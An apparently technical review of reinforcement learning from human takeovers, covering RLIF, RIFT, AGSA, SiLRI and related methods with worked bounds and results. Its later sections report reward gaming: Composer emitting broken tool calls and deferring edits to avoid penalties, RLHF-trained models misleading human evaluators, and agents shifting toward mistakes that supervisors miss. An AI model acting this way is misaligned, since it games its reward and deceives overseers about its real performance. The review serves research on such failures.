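The two rewards can be connected if the intervener judges by the reference policy's standard. Each bad action then lowers the expected takeover reward by 2β − 1, or 0.9 when β is 0.95. A policy within τ of the best can afford at most τ/(2β − 1) bad actions, with later ones discounted, and each of them can cost up to 1/(1 − γ) in true value. This gives

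V_π ≥ V_ref − δ/(1 − γ) − τ/((2β − 1)(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the learned policy's value is at most 5 + 11 = 16 below the reference policy's, on a scale of 0 to 100. With τ = 1, the last term alone is 111, which exceeds the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 takes 100 times as much data.

The coefficient C causes a further difficulty when the intervener is a poor driver. The proof treats a share β of the data as if the reference policy had produced it. In RLIF, the reference policy is used only to judge actions, and the takeover data come from the expert's driving. Also, β is the chance of a takeover after a bad action rather than the share of time the intervener drives, and in the pen task takeovers became rarer as the agent improved.

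If the expert always chooses the 0.2 action, their driving contains no examples of the best action, so the coefficient for the truly optimal policy is infinite unless the recordings or the agent's own exploration supply some. Under the simulated rule, however, the expert's policy is itself optimal for the takeover reward. The expert's data cover that policy perfectly, with a coefficient of 1, so the agent needs the least data to learn an exact copy of the bad driver's policy.

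## When is avoiding takeovers enough to do the task?

Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction with a parcel. It can reach the customer through a safe corridor or a forbidden zone, or it can stay where it is. A supervisor stops the robot whenever it enters the zone and otherwise leaves it alone. The robot gets a reward of −1 each time the supervisor stops it, and no other reward.

With enough training, the robot stops crossing the zone, but it has no incentive to deliver the parcel. Taking the corridor and staying at the junction both have a return of 0, so a robot that waits forever does as well as one that delivers. If the supervisor also takes over whenever the robot waits, the robot can avoid takeovers only by taking the corridor, even though the algorithm and the size of the penalty are unchanged.

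Pronovost and colleagues developed a general theory of which policies remain once an agent has learned to avoid takeovers, and how much those policies can differ in performance on the real task.

### The shape of the problem

The theory describes a policy by its *state–action visitation* d(s, a), the share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted by γ. The shares sum to 1.

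With γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 0.1 and all later steps share the other 0.9. Assume the corridor takes one step and the robot then stays at the customer's door. A robot that leaves at once has a visitation of 0.1 for "take the corridor" and 0.9 for "rest at the door". A robot that waits forever has a visitation of 1 for "wait at the junction".

If φ(s, a) is the probability of a takeover for each state and action, the expected takeover rate is

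I(d) = Σ φ(s, a) × d(s, a)

summed over all states and actions. The average task reward has the same form, with the true reward r(s, a) in place of φ(s, a). In the table, entering the corridor has a true reward of 1, entering the zone has −1 and everything else has 0.

| Behaviour | Takeover rate if the supervisor objects only to the zone | Takeover rate if the supervisor also objects to waiting | Average task reward |
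|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the zone | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The takeover rate is a linear function of the visitation. If one policy's visitation is halfway between those of two others, its takeover rate is halfway between theirs.

The visitations that an agent can achieve form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube, often in many more dimensions. Its sides are flat because the constraints on visitations are linear too: no share can be negative, and the agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it. For the delivery robot, the polytope is a triangle with the three behaviours in the table at its corners. Policies that choose at random account for the other points in the triangle.

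On a flat-sided shape, a linear function is lowest at a single corner, along a whole edge, or across a larger flat part, each of which is called a *face*. When the supervisor objects only to the zone, the face with the fewest takeovers is the edge between the corridor and waiting, so the learner does equally well with any mixture of the two. When the supervisor also objects to waiting, that face is just the corridor corner.

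If at least one policy avoids takeovers completely, the face is simply the set of policies that never take an action barred in the current state. The barred actions include those that look harmless but can lead to a state where a takeover is unavoidable. Penalizing takeovers rules out the barred actions but gives the agent no reason to prefer one remaining action over another.

### How much the takeovers leave open

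Pronovost and colleagues call a supervisor's rule *informative* if the policies on this face do about equally well at the true task. If the average task reward of any two of them differs by at most ε, whichever one the agent learns is within ε of the best policy on the face. In the delivery example, the largest such difference is 0.1 for the supervisor who objects only to the zone, and 0 for the one who also objects to waiting.

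The number of policies on the face does not matter. In the experiments of Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both strategies usually succeeded, so a supervisor who accepts either grasp gives the robot a choice without making it worse at the task.

The face must contain a good policy as well as have a small spread. If a supervisor stops the robot whenever it moves, waiting is the only takeover-free policy, so the spread is 0, but the robot never delivers anything. Checking either condition requires the true task reward, which takeover methods are designed not to need.

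When the spread is large, no rule for choosing among the remaining policies can be right for every task. For any policy the rule selects, another policy on the face performs some action in some state more or less often, and the selected policy is the wrong choice for a task that rewards that difference. The information needed to choose correctly must therefore come from a source other than the takeovers.

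### What RLIF does with the choice

RLIF's penalty narrows the choice to takeover-free policies but doesn't distinguish among them. Pronovost and colleagues show that, in the limit, RLIF optimises a reward of zero among these policies.

Luo and colleagues used RLPD, a learning algorithm that builds on soft actor-critic, which adds a small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the agent's choices, to keep the agent exploring. If all takeover-free policies have the same reward, this bonus determines which one the algorithm favors, however small the bonus is.

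If the supervisor objects only to the zone, the robot has two permitted actions at the junction but only one at the door. The policy with the highest entropy bonus therefore tends to stay at the junction, where it waits with a probability of 84% at each step. It delivers eventually, but because of the delay it earns only about two thirds of the discounted task reward. If the robot also had a second harmless action at the door, such as turning on the spot, it would leave the junction with a probability of 50% at each step. How soon it delivers would then depend on how many harmless actions it has at the door, which is irrelevant to the task.

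In a real training run, the network's starting weights and any recordings in the replay buffer also affect the outcome. This fits the earlier evidence that expert recordings probably contributed a good deal to RLIF's high scores in simulation.

### A prior policy in place of the missing reward

Pronovost and colleagues propose a remedy called residual intervention fine-tuning, or RIFT. It keeps the takeover penalty and adds a cost for departing from a prior policy π₀, usually one trained by imitation. RIFT looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

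Σ γᵗ × [−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ in state s_t. It is 0 if they are identical. The number ω sets how much this difference counts, and RLIF corresponds to ω = 0.

Rearranging the formula turns it into an ordinary learning problem with the reward

−φ(s, a) + ω × log π₀(a | s)

and an entropy bonus of weight ω. The second term takes the place of the missing task reward. An action that the prior chooses 60% of the time has a log-probability of −0.51, and one that it chooses 10% of the time has −2.30, so the agent prefers what the prior would probably have done.

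Suppose that under its prior, the robot takes the corridor 60% of the time, crosses the zone 30% and waits 10%, for a discounted task return of 0.33. The supervisor objects only to the zone. If ω is very small, the robot trained with RIFT stops crossing the zone and takes the corridor with about 90% probability at each step, which raises its return to 0.99 out of 1. The robot learns to avoid the zone from the takeovers, but it already tends to deliver because of its prior.

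The prior's log-probabilities can also cause problems. The software that Pronovost and colleagues used squeezes continuous actions into the range from −1 to 1, which can give extreme actions a higher probability density than the prior's usual action. On the simulated half-cheetah, performance collapsed even without a takeover penalty, probably because the policy drifted towards these extremes. The researchers replaced the log-probability with a penalty based on the squared distance from the prior's usual action. At their standard setting of ω = 0.001, moving one control 0.5 away from that action incurs a penalty of 0.05 per step, compared with 1 for a takeover.

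### Fewer takeovers, but not always better work

RIFT's central guarantee is that its ideal solution has fewer expected takeovers than the prior, unless the prior already has the fewest possible. The solution does at least as well as the prior on takeovers and distance from the prior combined. A policy that differs from the prior is some distance from it, so it can do as well only by having fewer takeovers. If the prior gives the necessary actions some probability, a small step toward a policy with fewer takeovers always improves the combined score, because expected takeovers fall in proportion to the step, while the distance penalty grows with the square of the step.

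This guarantee covers takeovers, not the task. For example, a robot might never enter the zone, but a nervous supervisor needlessly stops one in 20 of its corridor trips. The robot can then avoid every takeover only by staying at the junction. Its prior gives a 90% probability to taking the corridor and 10% to waiting. With ω = 0.001, the penalty for departing from the prior by waiting for ever is 0.023, while the expected takeover penalty for taking the corridor is 0.05, so RIFT's robot learns to wait. With ω = 0.01, the penalty for waiting rises to 0.23 and the penalty for delivering stays at about 0.05, so the robot usually delivers.

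Pronovost and colleagues also prove a bound on task performance. Suppose the prior's log-probability matches the true reward to within ε for every permitted action. The average reward of the learned policy, in the limit of a very small ω, is then within

2ε + log(number of actions)

of the best takeover-free policy. With three actions, the logarithm is 1.1. If the true reward varies by no more than 1 between steps, the bound is uninformative even when ε is 0. The logarithm comes from the entropy bonus, and it disappears if the comparison also gives the best policy that bonus. Either way, few imitation policies are likely to have log-probabilities that closely match the true reward.

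Another result is that a small takeover penalty moves the agent closer to an expert if takeovers fall mainly on states and actions that the agent visits more than the expert does. Because the takeover rate is linear, this means the agent must have a higher takeover rate than the expert would have under the same supervisor. This condition fails with the nervous supervisor once the robot has started to wait, because the waiting robot has no takeovers, while an expert courier would sometimes have one in the corridor. The penalty then pushes the robot away from the expert.

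The same result explains why even a crude stop button can help. The supervisor only has to react to situations that the agent gets into more often than an expert would, and doesn't need to see the agent's actions. But the result applies only to small changes, and Pronovost and colleagues stress that it doesn't show RIFT ends up with the expert's policy.

### The lander that avoids the ground

All the interveners in the experiments were simulated. Pronovost and colleagues first trained an optimal policy for each task using the true reward. In the main tests, this simulated expert stopped the agent only for mistakes that reduced value by more than a threshold B. The priors were imitation policies trained on recordings of the same expert.

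In one task, a lunar lander, the researchers set the threshold B to 1, 3 or 5. A higher threshold allows larger mistakes, which makes the takeovers less informative. The prior landed successfully about half the time. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF at all three thresholds, and its advantage was greatest at B = 5, where the takeovers were least informative. The researchers chose the thresholds based on RLIF's performance, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how strict a supervisor has to be in general.

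The half-cheetah and a two-legged walker showed a similar pattern. On the half-cheetah, ω = 0.001 worked best with highly informative takeovers and ω = 0.01 with less informative ones. The theory predicts this, since the prior has to contribute more when the takeovers are less informative. A value within a factor of ten of the best was usually good enough, so ω didn't need much tuning.

A value threshold makes it hard to see exactly what the supervisor objects to, so the researchers also tried simpler rules for the lander. They plotted the expert's flights, marked regions the expert never entered, and stopped the agent whenever it entered one. One rule was based on the lander's descent speed, and others on its horizontal behaviour.

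Under all of these rules, RLIF avoided takeovers by keeping away from the ground. Its flight paths also differed noticeably between training runs, as expected if many policies earn the same reward. RIFT reached the landing area but sometimes crashed under the horizontal rules, which did not penalise hitting the ground.

The researchers then tightened the descent rule until it overlapped partly, and then fully, with the expert's flights. An agent could no longer land as the expert did without being stopped. RLIF again stayed in the air. RIFT learned to descend very slowly, unlike the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing. This is encouraging because the theory assumes that the expert avoids takeovers, and that was no longer true.

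In a further experiment, the researchers trained a new prior from scratch using only the takeover penalty. It succeeded about half the time, much like the imitation prior, but RIFT did not really improve on RLIF when starting from this policy. The new prior had learned only from takeovers, so staying close to it added no information about landing. A randomly initialised prior was worse than none, and with ω = 100 the agent stayed close to its prior and hardly improved.

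RIFT's good results therefore depend on a prior that already contains information about the task. Here the prior came from recordings of an optimal policy, which are usually more consistent than people's demonstrations. For a new task, there may be no demonstrations at all.

### Missed, needless and late takeovers

Real supervisors make mistakes, so Pronovost and colleagues also added random errors to the simulated takeovers. The table gives some of the success rates.

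| Supervisor's errors | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a takeover | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 80% of good episodes | 47% | 92% |
| Needlessly stops 95% of good episodes | 38% | 85% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

If the supervisor misses some bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step shrinks, but avoiding bad steps is still the best policy. For example, missing 80% of them cuts the average penalty from 1 to 0.2. RIFT did well even when the supervisor caught only one bad step in 100.

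Needless stops hurt RIFT more because each one ended the episode, so the agent never saw what would have come next. The table's percentages are per episode, so they correspond to low error rates per step. A supervisor who needlessly presses the button on 0.3% of steps will interrupt about 59% of good 300-step attempts. The 5% rate in the original RLIF simulations would have interrupted nearly every attempt of that length, but those episodes continued after each takeover.

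RLIF's results also varied by 14 to 25 percentage points around these averages, so most of the differences between its rows mean little. Its 59% in the last row, for example, isn't evidence that more needless stops helped. At that error rate, RIFT had no clear advantage.

Late takeovers were also a weakness of RLIF. Training can propagate the penalty back to the original mistake, but any sensible attempts to recover in between lose more value than the mistake does, because they are closer to the takeover.

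### What the supervisor has to object to

Whether real takeovers are informative depends partly on how much effort they take. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Their method, MILE, models the probability of a takeover as

Φ(gap − c)

where the gap is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, and c is the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With c = 2, a gap of 4 leads to a takeover 98% of the time, a gap of 2 does so 50% of the time, and a gap of 1 only 16% of the time. If stepping in is tiring, many mediocre policies will have few takeovers.

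In a study with ten people, this model predicted takeovers better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a baseline that always predicted no takeover. But it considers only the current moment, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people often watch for a while before taking control.

People tend to respond to stalled progress, so they are more likely to object to a waiting robot. If the only reward is at the goal and γ = 0.99, a robot that moves towards the goal for ten steps gains almost 11% in value, while a waiting robot gains nothing. This difference is much easier to notice than the 1% at stake in a single step.

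When some takeovers are needless, how long the supervisor waits before interrupting an idle robot also matters. If we leave out the prior, the nervous supervisor who stops one corridor trip in 20 gives each trip an expected penalty of 0.05. If this supervisor also takes over at every 20th idle step, waiting forever has a penalty of 0.15 with γ = 0.9, so the robot delivers. If the supervisor takes over only at every 50th idle step, the penalty for waiting is 0.006 and the robot stays at the junction. The supervisor objects to idling in both cases, but in the second case the takeovers come so late that their discounted penalty is smaller than the expected penalty from needless takeovers in the corridor.

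A takeover penalty alone is therefore enough if some policy that does the task well has a lower discounted total penalty than every policy that does it badly. The difference has to be large enough to detect despite errors in the value estimates. The agent also needs some experience of the good behaviour, from its own exploration or from recordings. The operator in RLIF's peg experiment probably came close to meeting these conditions. A safety driver who reacts only to danger does not meet them, so a car trained on that driver's takeovers also needs a prior policy or a task reward.

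The agent must also observe what the supervisor reacts to. If the supervisor objects to the 20th idle step and the robot has no memory or clock, all idle steps look the same to it. The robot will learn that waiting is slightly bad at any time, including when it pauses to let someone pass.

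## Which steps should be penalised, how much, and alongside what?

A supervisor who interrupts a robot at its 20th idle step objects to all the waiting, but RLIF penalises only the last step, with a reward of −1. The learning algorithm then has to work out which earlier actions contributed to the interruption, which researchers call the *credit assignment problem*. Designers have tried moving the penalty earlier or later, changing its size, and adding other training signals.

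### Blame and credit around a takeover

People react late to a robot's mistakes. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), which describes an imitation method, models this delay by having the expert take over once the robot's accumulated errors cross a threshold, so a higher threshold means a later takeover. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the robot makes ten decisions a second, RLIF applies its penalty 15 steps after the mistake.

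Penalising the steps after the takeover punishes the agent for actions the person chose, but rewarding them can also backfire. Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built after their study of human supervisors, gives a bonus for every step under human control, so that the robot explores what the person tried. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this bonus would also raise the value of the robot's actions before the takeover. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, a ten-step correction would add about 9.5 to the value of the action that provoked it, so the robot would learn to provoke more takeovers.

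Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One learns from the task reward only. The other, which guides the policy, learns towards

r + bonus + γ × Q_task(next state, next action)

The future term comes from the task-only estimate, so the bonus stays on the human's own steps.

A task reward can leak in the same way. If a person rescues the robot and finishes the job, the reward for success spreads back to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies this undeserved credit as a cause of inflated value estimates, and uses a model of task progress to find the poor steps. Suppose the reward for success is 10, γ is 0.97 and the person succeeds 30 steps after the mistake. The mistake can then appear to be worth about 4. A takeover penalty helps cancel some of this credit, so it can be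 useful even in a system that already has a task reward.

### Before, during or after the takeover

An early system penalised every step under human control. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a drone to fly through obstacles towards a goal. They replaced the reward r with

r − 5g

where g is 1 on steps flown by the expert and 0 on all others. The policy learned only from its own steps, but the value estimates ran through the expert's steps too, so the drone could learn to avoid a takeover in advance.

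With this rule, the penalty for a mistake depends on how long the expert keeps control. At the γ of 0.96 used for the drone, the penalty is about 23 for a 5-step takeover and about 70 for a 20-step takeover. A serious mistake may well take longer to repair, but a minor one also takes longer when the operator is slow.

In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply a penalty of 10 to only the first step of each takeover, because the agent no longer controls what happens after that. They tested this on two simulated driving tasks, a left turn across traffic and steering in a dense highway queue.

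In the published algorithm, the penalty falls on the first step of the takeover. That step already contains the human's action, so the penalty lowers the estimated value of the correction itself, even though another part of the training teaches the policy to copy it. RLIF avoids this conflict by putting its −1 one step earlier, on the agent's last action.

Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, reach further back. Their robot arm starts with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, which stays fixed while a second network learns corrections to add to its actions. Each of the last three steps before a takeover gets a penalty of

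0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

with i = 0 for the last step, 1 for the one before and 2 for the one before that. The penalties are therefore 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. They shrink because an earlier step is less certain to have contributed to the takeover.

However, the agent maximises its return, which adds up all later penalties. With γ = 0.97, an agent that prevents the takeover at the last step avoids a penalty of 0.05, while one that prevents it two steps earlier avoids a total of 0.094. The decaying penalty thus gives the agent more reason to act early than late, whereas a single penalty on the last step gives it slightly less. But the arm makes seven decisions a second, so the three penalised steps cover less than half a second. If the operator takes longer than that to react, none of the penalties falls on the mistake itself.

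*ROVE* (2026) moves the penalty later, into the period of human control. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, controls a humanoid robot with dexterous hands by motion capture, and first has to match the robot's pose. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress, so ROVE applies the penalty when this adaptation stage ends. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, a successful finish has 0, and an unassisted failure or the end of the adaptation stage has −500.

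Placing the penalty at the end of the operator's fumbling is meant to keep the policy from learning to fumble, not to blame the robot. ROVE trains its policy on all the recorded actions, including the operator's, and favours those that its value estimates mark as good. Suppose the operator takes over at step 100, fumbles until step 130 and finishes the task at step 200. The recorded return from step 110 is −589 if the penalty falls at step 130. If the penalty falls at step 100, that return is only −90, and the fumbling looks like part of a good recovery.

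The test of this choice used one task, erasing marks from a whiteboard. The test also varied the critic horizon, which is the number of recorded steps whose rewards ROVE sums before relying on a value estimate for the rest.

| Critic horizon | Position of the penalty | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of adaptation | 16 (80%) |
| 50 steps | End of adaptation | 13 (65%) |
| 50 steps | Start of the takeover | 10 (50%) |

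Only the last two rows of the table isolate the effect of timing. A difference of three trials in 20 could easily be due to chance, and the table has no result for an early penalty with the better horizon. The argument for waiting is sensible, but it applies mainly to systems that copy the operator's actions and whose controls are hard to pick up mid-task.

### How large a penalty?

Wu and colleagues penalised a takeover as heavily as a crash, at −10, and gave +10 for success. ROVE also treats a takeover as a failure. Res-HIL gives 10 for success but subtracts less than 0.1 in total for a takeover. Just before success, the robot loses 0.3 by delaying one step (a seventh of a second), which is more than it loses by needing help. It loses more from a takeover than from a one-step delay only when success is nearly 40 steps away or further.

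Iavorskaia and colleagues found that removing even this small penalty made a clear difference. On the easier of their two peg-insertion tasks, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes, and the operator had to keep intervening throughout. The success reward alone could evidently teach most of the task, so the penalty mainly sped up learning. It arrives within a step or two of the problem, while the success reward has to spread back from the end of the episode.

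Iavorskaia and colleagues also penalise only the first two takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties cannot outweigh success. This cap hardly seems necessary at their settings, since even ten penalised takeovers would subtract less than 1 in total. It would matter more with RLIF's penalty of −1. A cap also makes the penalty inconsistent, because the same action in the same situation is penalised or not depending on how many takeovers have already happened, which the robot's cameras don't show. The tests removed the whole penalty at once, so they give no separate evidence for the cap or the decay.

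Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to worry about the size of the penalty. They argue in an appendix that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable. The proof treats the penalty as *potential-based shaping*, a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best, because the agent gets back on leaving a bad state whatever it lost on entering. With γ = 0.95, an agent penalised 10 on entering should get back about 10.5 on leaving, but the algorithm never gives this reward.

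Their conclusion still holds in the simple case where the best policy never triggers a takeover, because a penalty of any size can then only lower the value of other policies. If people sometimes take over needlessly, the best policy is penalised too, and a large penalty can make a worse policy look better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to maintain, since judgement varies between people and with a person's physical and mental state. The clearest evidence on penalty size is still SAILR's half-cheetah test, in which larger penalties made the robot safer but slower.

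### A learned gate instead of an alert human

All these designs adjust the penalty to allow for imperfect takeovers. AGSA (agent-gated shared autonomy), the system in which a gating agent asks the human to take control, is designed to improve the takeovers themselves. Xue and colleagues train the gating agent to estimate two values in each state, one for requesting human control and one for letting the learner continue. The agent makes a request when the first value is higher, and the person then drives for four steps.

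The gating agent learns from the person's ratings and comparisons. A second model converts the comparisons into a reward for each step, using the rule

probability that A is better than B = 1/(1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the total inferred rewards of two stretches of the person's driving. If A's total is higher by 1, for example, the model predicts that the person will prefer A 73% of the time. The learner never sees these rewards, only the −1 before each request.

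Besides the bound on the shared driving, Xue and colleagues prove one for the learner alone. The best policy under the −1 rewards is worth at least

V_human − 4e/(1 − γ)²

where V_human is the value of the human's driving and e is the largest error in the inferred reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this says nothing unless e is below 0.0025. The guarantee is also relative to the human's driving, so it promises little if the person drives badly, although the learner may do better than the bound.

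The proof assumes that the gating agent has computed its values exactly, that it was trained on the comparisons alone, and that the learner can avoid requests. The real gating agent also uses the ratings. The condition on e is the hardest to meet, because the error must be tiny for every state and action. Xue and colleagues report that the inferred reward, which comes only from human driving, generalises poorly to the learner's behaviour. When they trained the learner directly on this reward instead of on the −1 signal, the average score on the simulated hopper fell from 94 to −3. It fell much less on walker (118 to 96) and half-cheetah (87 to 83).

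The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Students with little or no experience of the driving simulator supervised a car while the researchers added random control delays. After 20,000 steps, AGSA's learner completed 40% of test drives, while RLIF's completed 19%. AGSA needed human involvement on 7,900 of those steps, while RLIF required the person to watch all of them. Both learners used the same −1 penalty, so better-timed takeovers probably explain much of the difference. However, AGSA also collected extra feedback and left the human's driving out of training.

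The length of each takeover also mattered. AGSA's average on hopper dropped from 94 to 31 when the simulated expert kept control for ten steps instead of four.

### What the penalty cannot teach

An agent that only learns to avoid takeovers gets no practice in the states where someone always takes over. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained their drone with only its flight reward and a takeover penalty. It flew acceptably while the expert stood by, but collided in 42% of test flights when it flew alone. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that had learned from real collisions collided in 22.5%.

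Wang and colleagues then added an imitation term, which pulls the policy towards the expert's action on every step the expert controls. In simulation, with a simulated expert, the collision rate fell to zero over the last five evaluations on ten test courses, although the training data contained no collisions. The penalty taught the drone to avoid dangerous states, while the imitation term taught it how to recover from them. On a real drone with a human operator, takeovers became much less frequent, but the researchers considered unaided test flights too dangerous.

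Removing imitation from Res-HIL cut success on the easy peg task to 20%, compared with 92% when only the penalty was removed. However, the imitation term covered both the original demonstrations and the later corrections, so the test doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

A policy that imitates people also copies their mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing a third of the simulated human's actions with random ones. The average distance before failure fell by 2.1% for their version of Wang and colleagues' method, which imitates the human, and rose by 3.6% for their version of HIRL, which uses a penalty but no imitation. These differences are small but in the expected direction. The poor guidance hardly affected Wu and colleagues' own method, which replays a human action more often in training when it has a higher estimated value than the policy's action.

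Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, drop the takeover penalty and concentrate on how far to trust the person in each state. Their method, SiLRI, has a task reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, so the robot pays for stalling whether or not anyone reacts. A separate network learns the person's usual action in each state and how much it varies. The policy then minimises

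[−Q(s, a) + λ(s) × (distance from the person's usual action)²] / (1 + λ(s))

The imitation weight λ(s) grows where the policy's actions differ from the person's by more than the person's actions normally vary, and shrinks towards zero elsewhere. Only the value estimate counts at λ = 0, while imitation has nine tenths of the weight at λ = 9. In one task, the robot hangs a decorative knot on a small hook. Operators pick up the knot in much the same way, so the robot copies them there. Their movements vary more at the hook, so the robot relies more on its value estimates at that stage.

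This robot reached 100% success after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as it trained on more poor corrections. Zhao and colleagues tested the weighting itself on a simpler task, closing the lid of a bin. Without imitation, the robot reached a similar level about 13 minutes later. With a fixed imitation weight of 0.5, it learned quickly but then got worse. The ICML 2026 version of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* covers nine real tasks and reports learning at least 50% faster than HIL-SERL.

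SiLRI's measure of trust is based on an operator's consistency, which doesn't guarantee skill. An operator who always approaches the hook from the wrong side looks reliable by this measure, and the robot will copy the habit until its value estimates are strong enough to overcome it.

### Few tests, and no penalty on its own

Imitation has the best support of these choices, since three research groups removed it and saw either slower learning or much worse results. Less evidence supports adding a takeover penalty to a system that already has a task reward. Res-HIL provides figures for one task, and Wu and colleagues show learning curves in which their penalty helped. ROVE's three trials are almost the only evidence on exactly where to place the penalty.

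None of the recent robot systems described here relies on the penalty alone. Q-OIL, GAINS, SiLRI, Res-HIL, ROVE and the preference-calibrated method all have a task reward, and at least two, Res-HIL and ROVE, add a takeover penalty to it. The dexterous hand in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* also has a task reward, and its policy separately minimises the predicted chance of a takeover. It completed 27 of 30 pick-and-place trials, compared with 18 for a similar method without predictions, but it also added a whole world model, so the takeover term may not account for all of the improvement.

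Of the two recent methods that do without a task reward, RIFT relies instead on a prior policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, and AGSA relies on people's ratings and comparisons. Zhao and colleagues observe that methods that learn from the takeover signal rather than the person's actions, including RLIF, have so far worked only in simulation or on simple real tasks.

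## Can the penalty fall without the behaviour improving?

A takeover happens only when the system makes a mistake and a supervisor notices it and acts, so the number of takeovers also falls if supervisors catch fewer mistakes. Researchers usually treat a fall as progress. Kendall and colleagues measured their car by the metres it drove per takeover, and Kahn and colleagues did the same with their sidewalk robot.

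### Mistakes and caught mistakes

If each takeover has a penalty of 1 and none is needless, the expected penalty per hour is

mistakes per hour × chance that the supervisor notices and acts

| Mistakes per hour | Share the supervisor catches | Expected penalty per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

The robot in the last row makes as many mistakes as the one in the first, but it has the lowest penalty of the three. The reward depends only on the product, so training can lower the penalty by reducing either factor.

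A supervisor who misses mistakes at random may do little harm, as Pronovost and colleagues found with RIFT. Misses are more harmful when they depend on the kind of mistake. Suppose the supervisor catches 90% of conspicuous mistakes and 20% of inconspicuous ones, and each catch adds 1 to the penalty. A robot that makes five of each per hour has an expected hourly penalty of 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, while one that makes ten inconspicuous mistakes per hour has an expected penalty of 2. The average catch rate has dropped from 55% to 20%, although the supervisor is as alert as before.

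A robot that makes no mistakes still does best, with a penalty of 0. The problem arises when training can't easily reach a mistake-free policy, or when the supervisor never catches some kinds of mistake, so they bring no penalty. As in Road Runner, this can happen without the agent knowing anything about the supervisor.

### A coding model trained on users' reactions

The closest case in a deployed product is Composer, the coding model of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The case is only an analogy for takeover penalties, because the users react to the model's work rather than take over from it.

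Composer reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to other software. The training system originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

This affected the difficult tasks because a discarded attempt scored better than a likely failure. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and a broken call, which gets the attempt discarded, counts as 0. If the model has a 30% chance of success, a real attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call is better. At a 70% chance, a real attempt is worth 0.4 and the broken call is worse. The model was still failing, but it was no longer penalised for these failures. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

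The other problem was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, so penalising them all would have been a poor fix. The reward never came to favour editing again, and without a correction the editing rate would have dropped sharply. The developers noticed the change because they were monitoring that rate, and they adjusted the reward to stabilise it.

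Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different users. With the newly trained version of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The drop in complaints resembles a drop in takeovers, and could also occur if users stopped bothering to complain. Lasting edits are better evidence of good work, but a model that put off risky edits could also improve this measure, because its remaining edits would be safer. They don't report how many tasks users completed, which would help show whether the model's behaviour improved.

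### Errors that people catch less often

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both factors of the product. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers compared two small models before and after this training, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

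Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In one version of the question-answering test, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, so the number they caught fell from about 59 in 100 to 35. If each caught error brought a penalty of 1, the total penalty for 100 wrong answers would have fallen by 41% without any reduction in errors. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

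*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the evaluator's top rating, but misleading language became more common. Neither result involves takeovers, and a robot's mistakes may be easier to see than mistakes in an argument. But both results show that training on people's judgements can make errors harder for people to catch, even when the developers did not intend this.

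### A penalty without a reward for success

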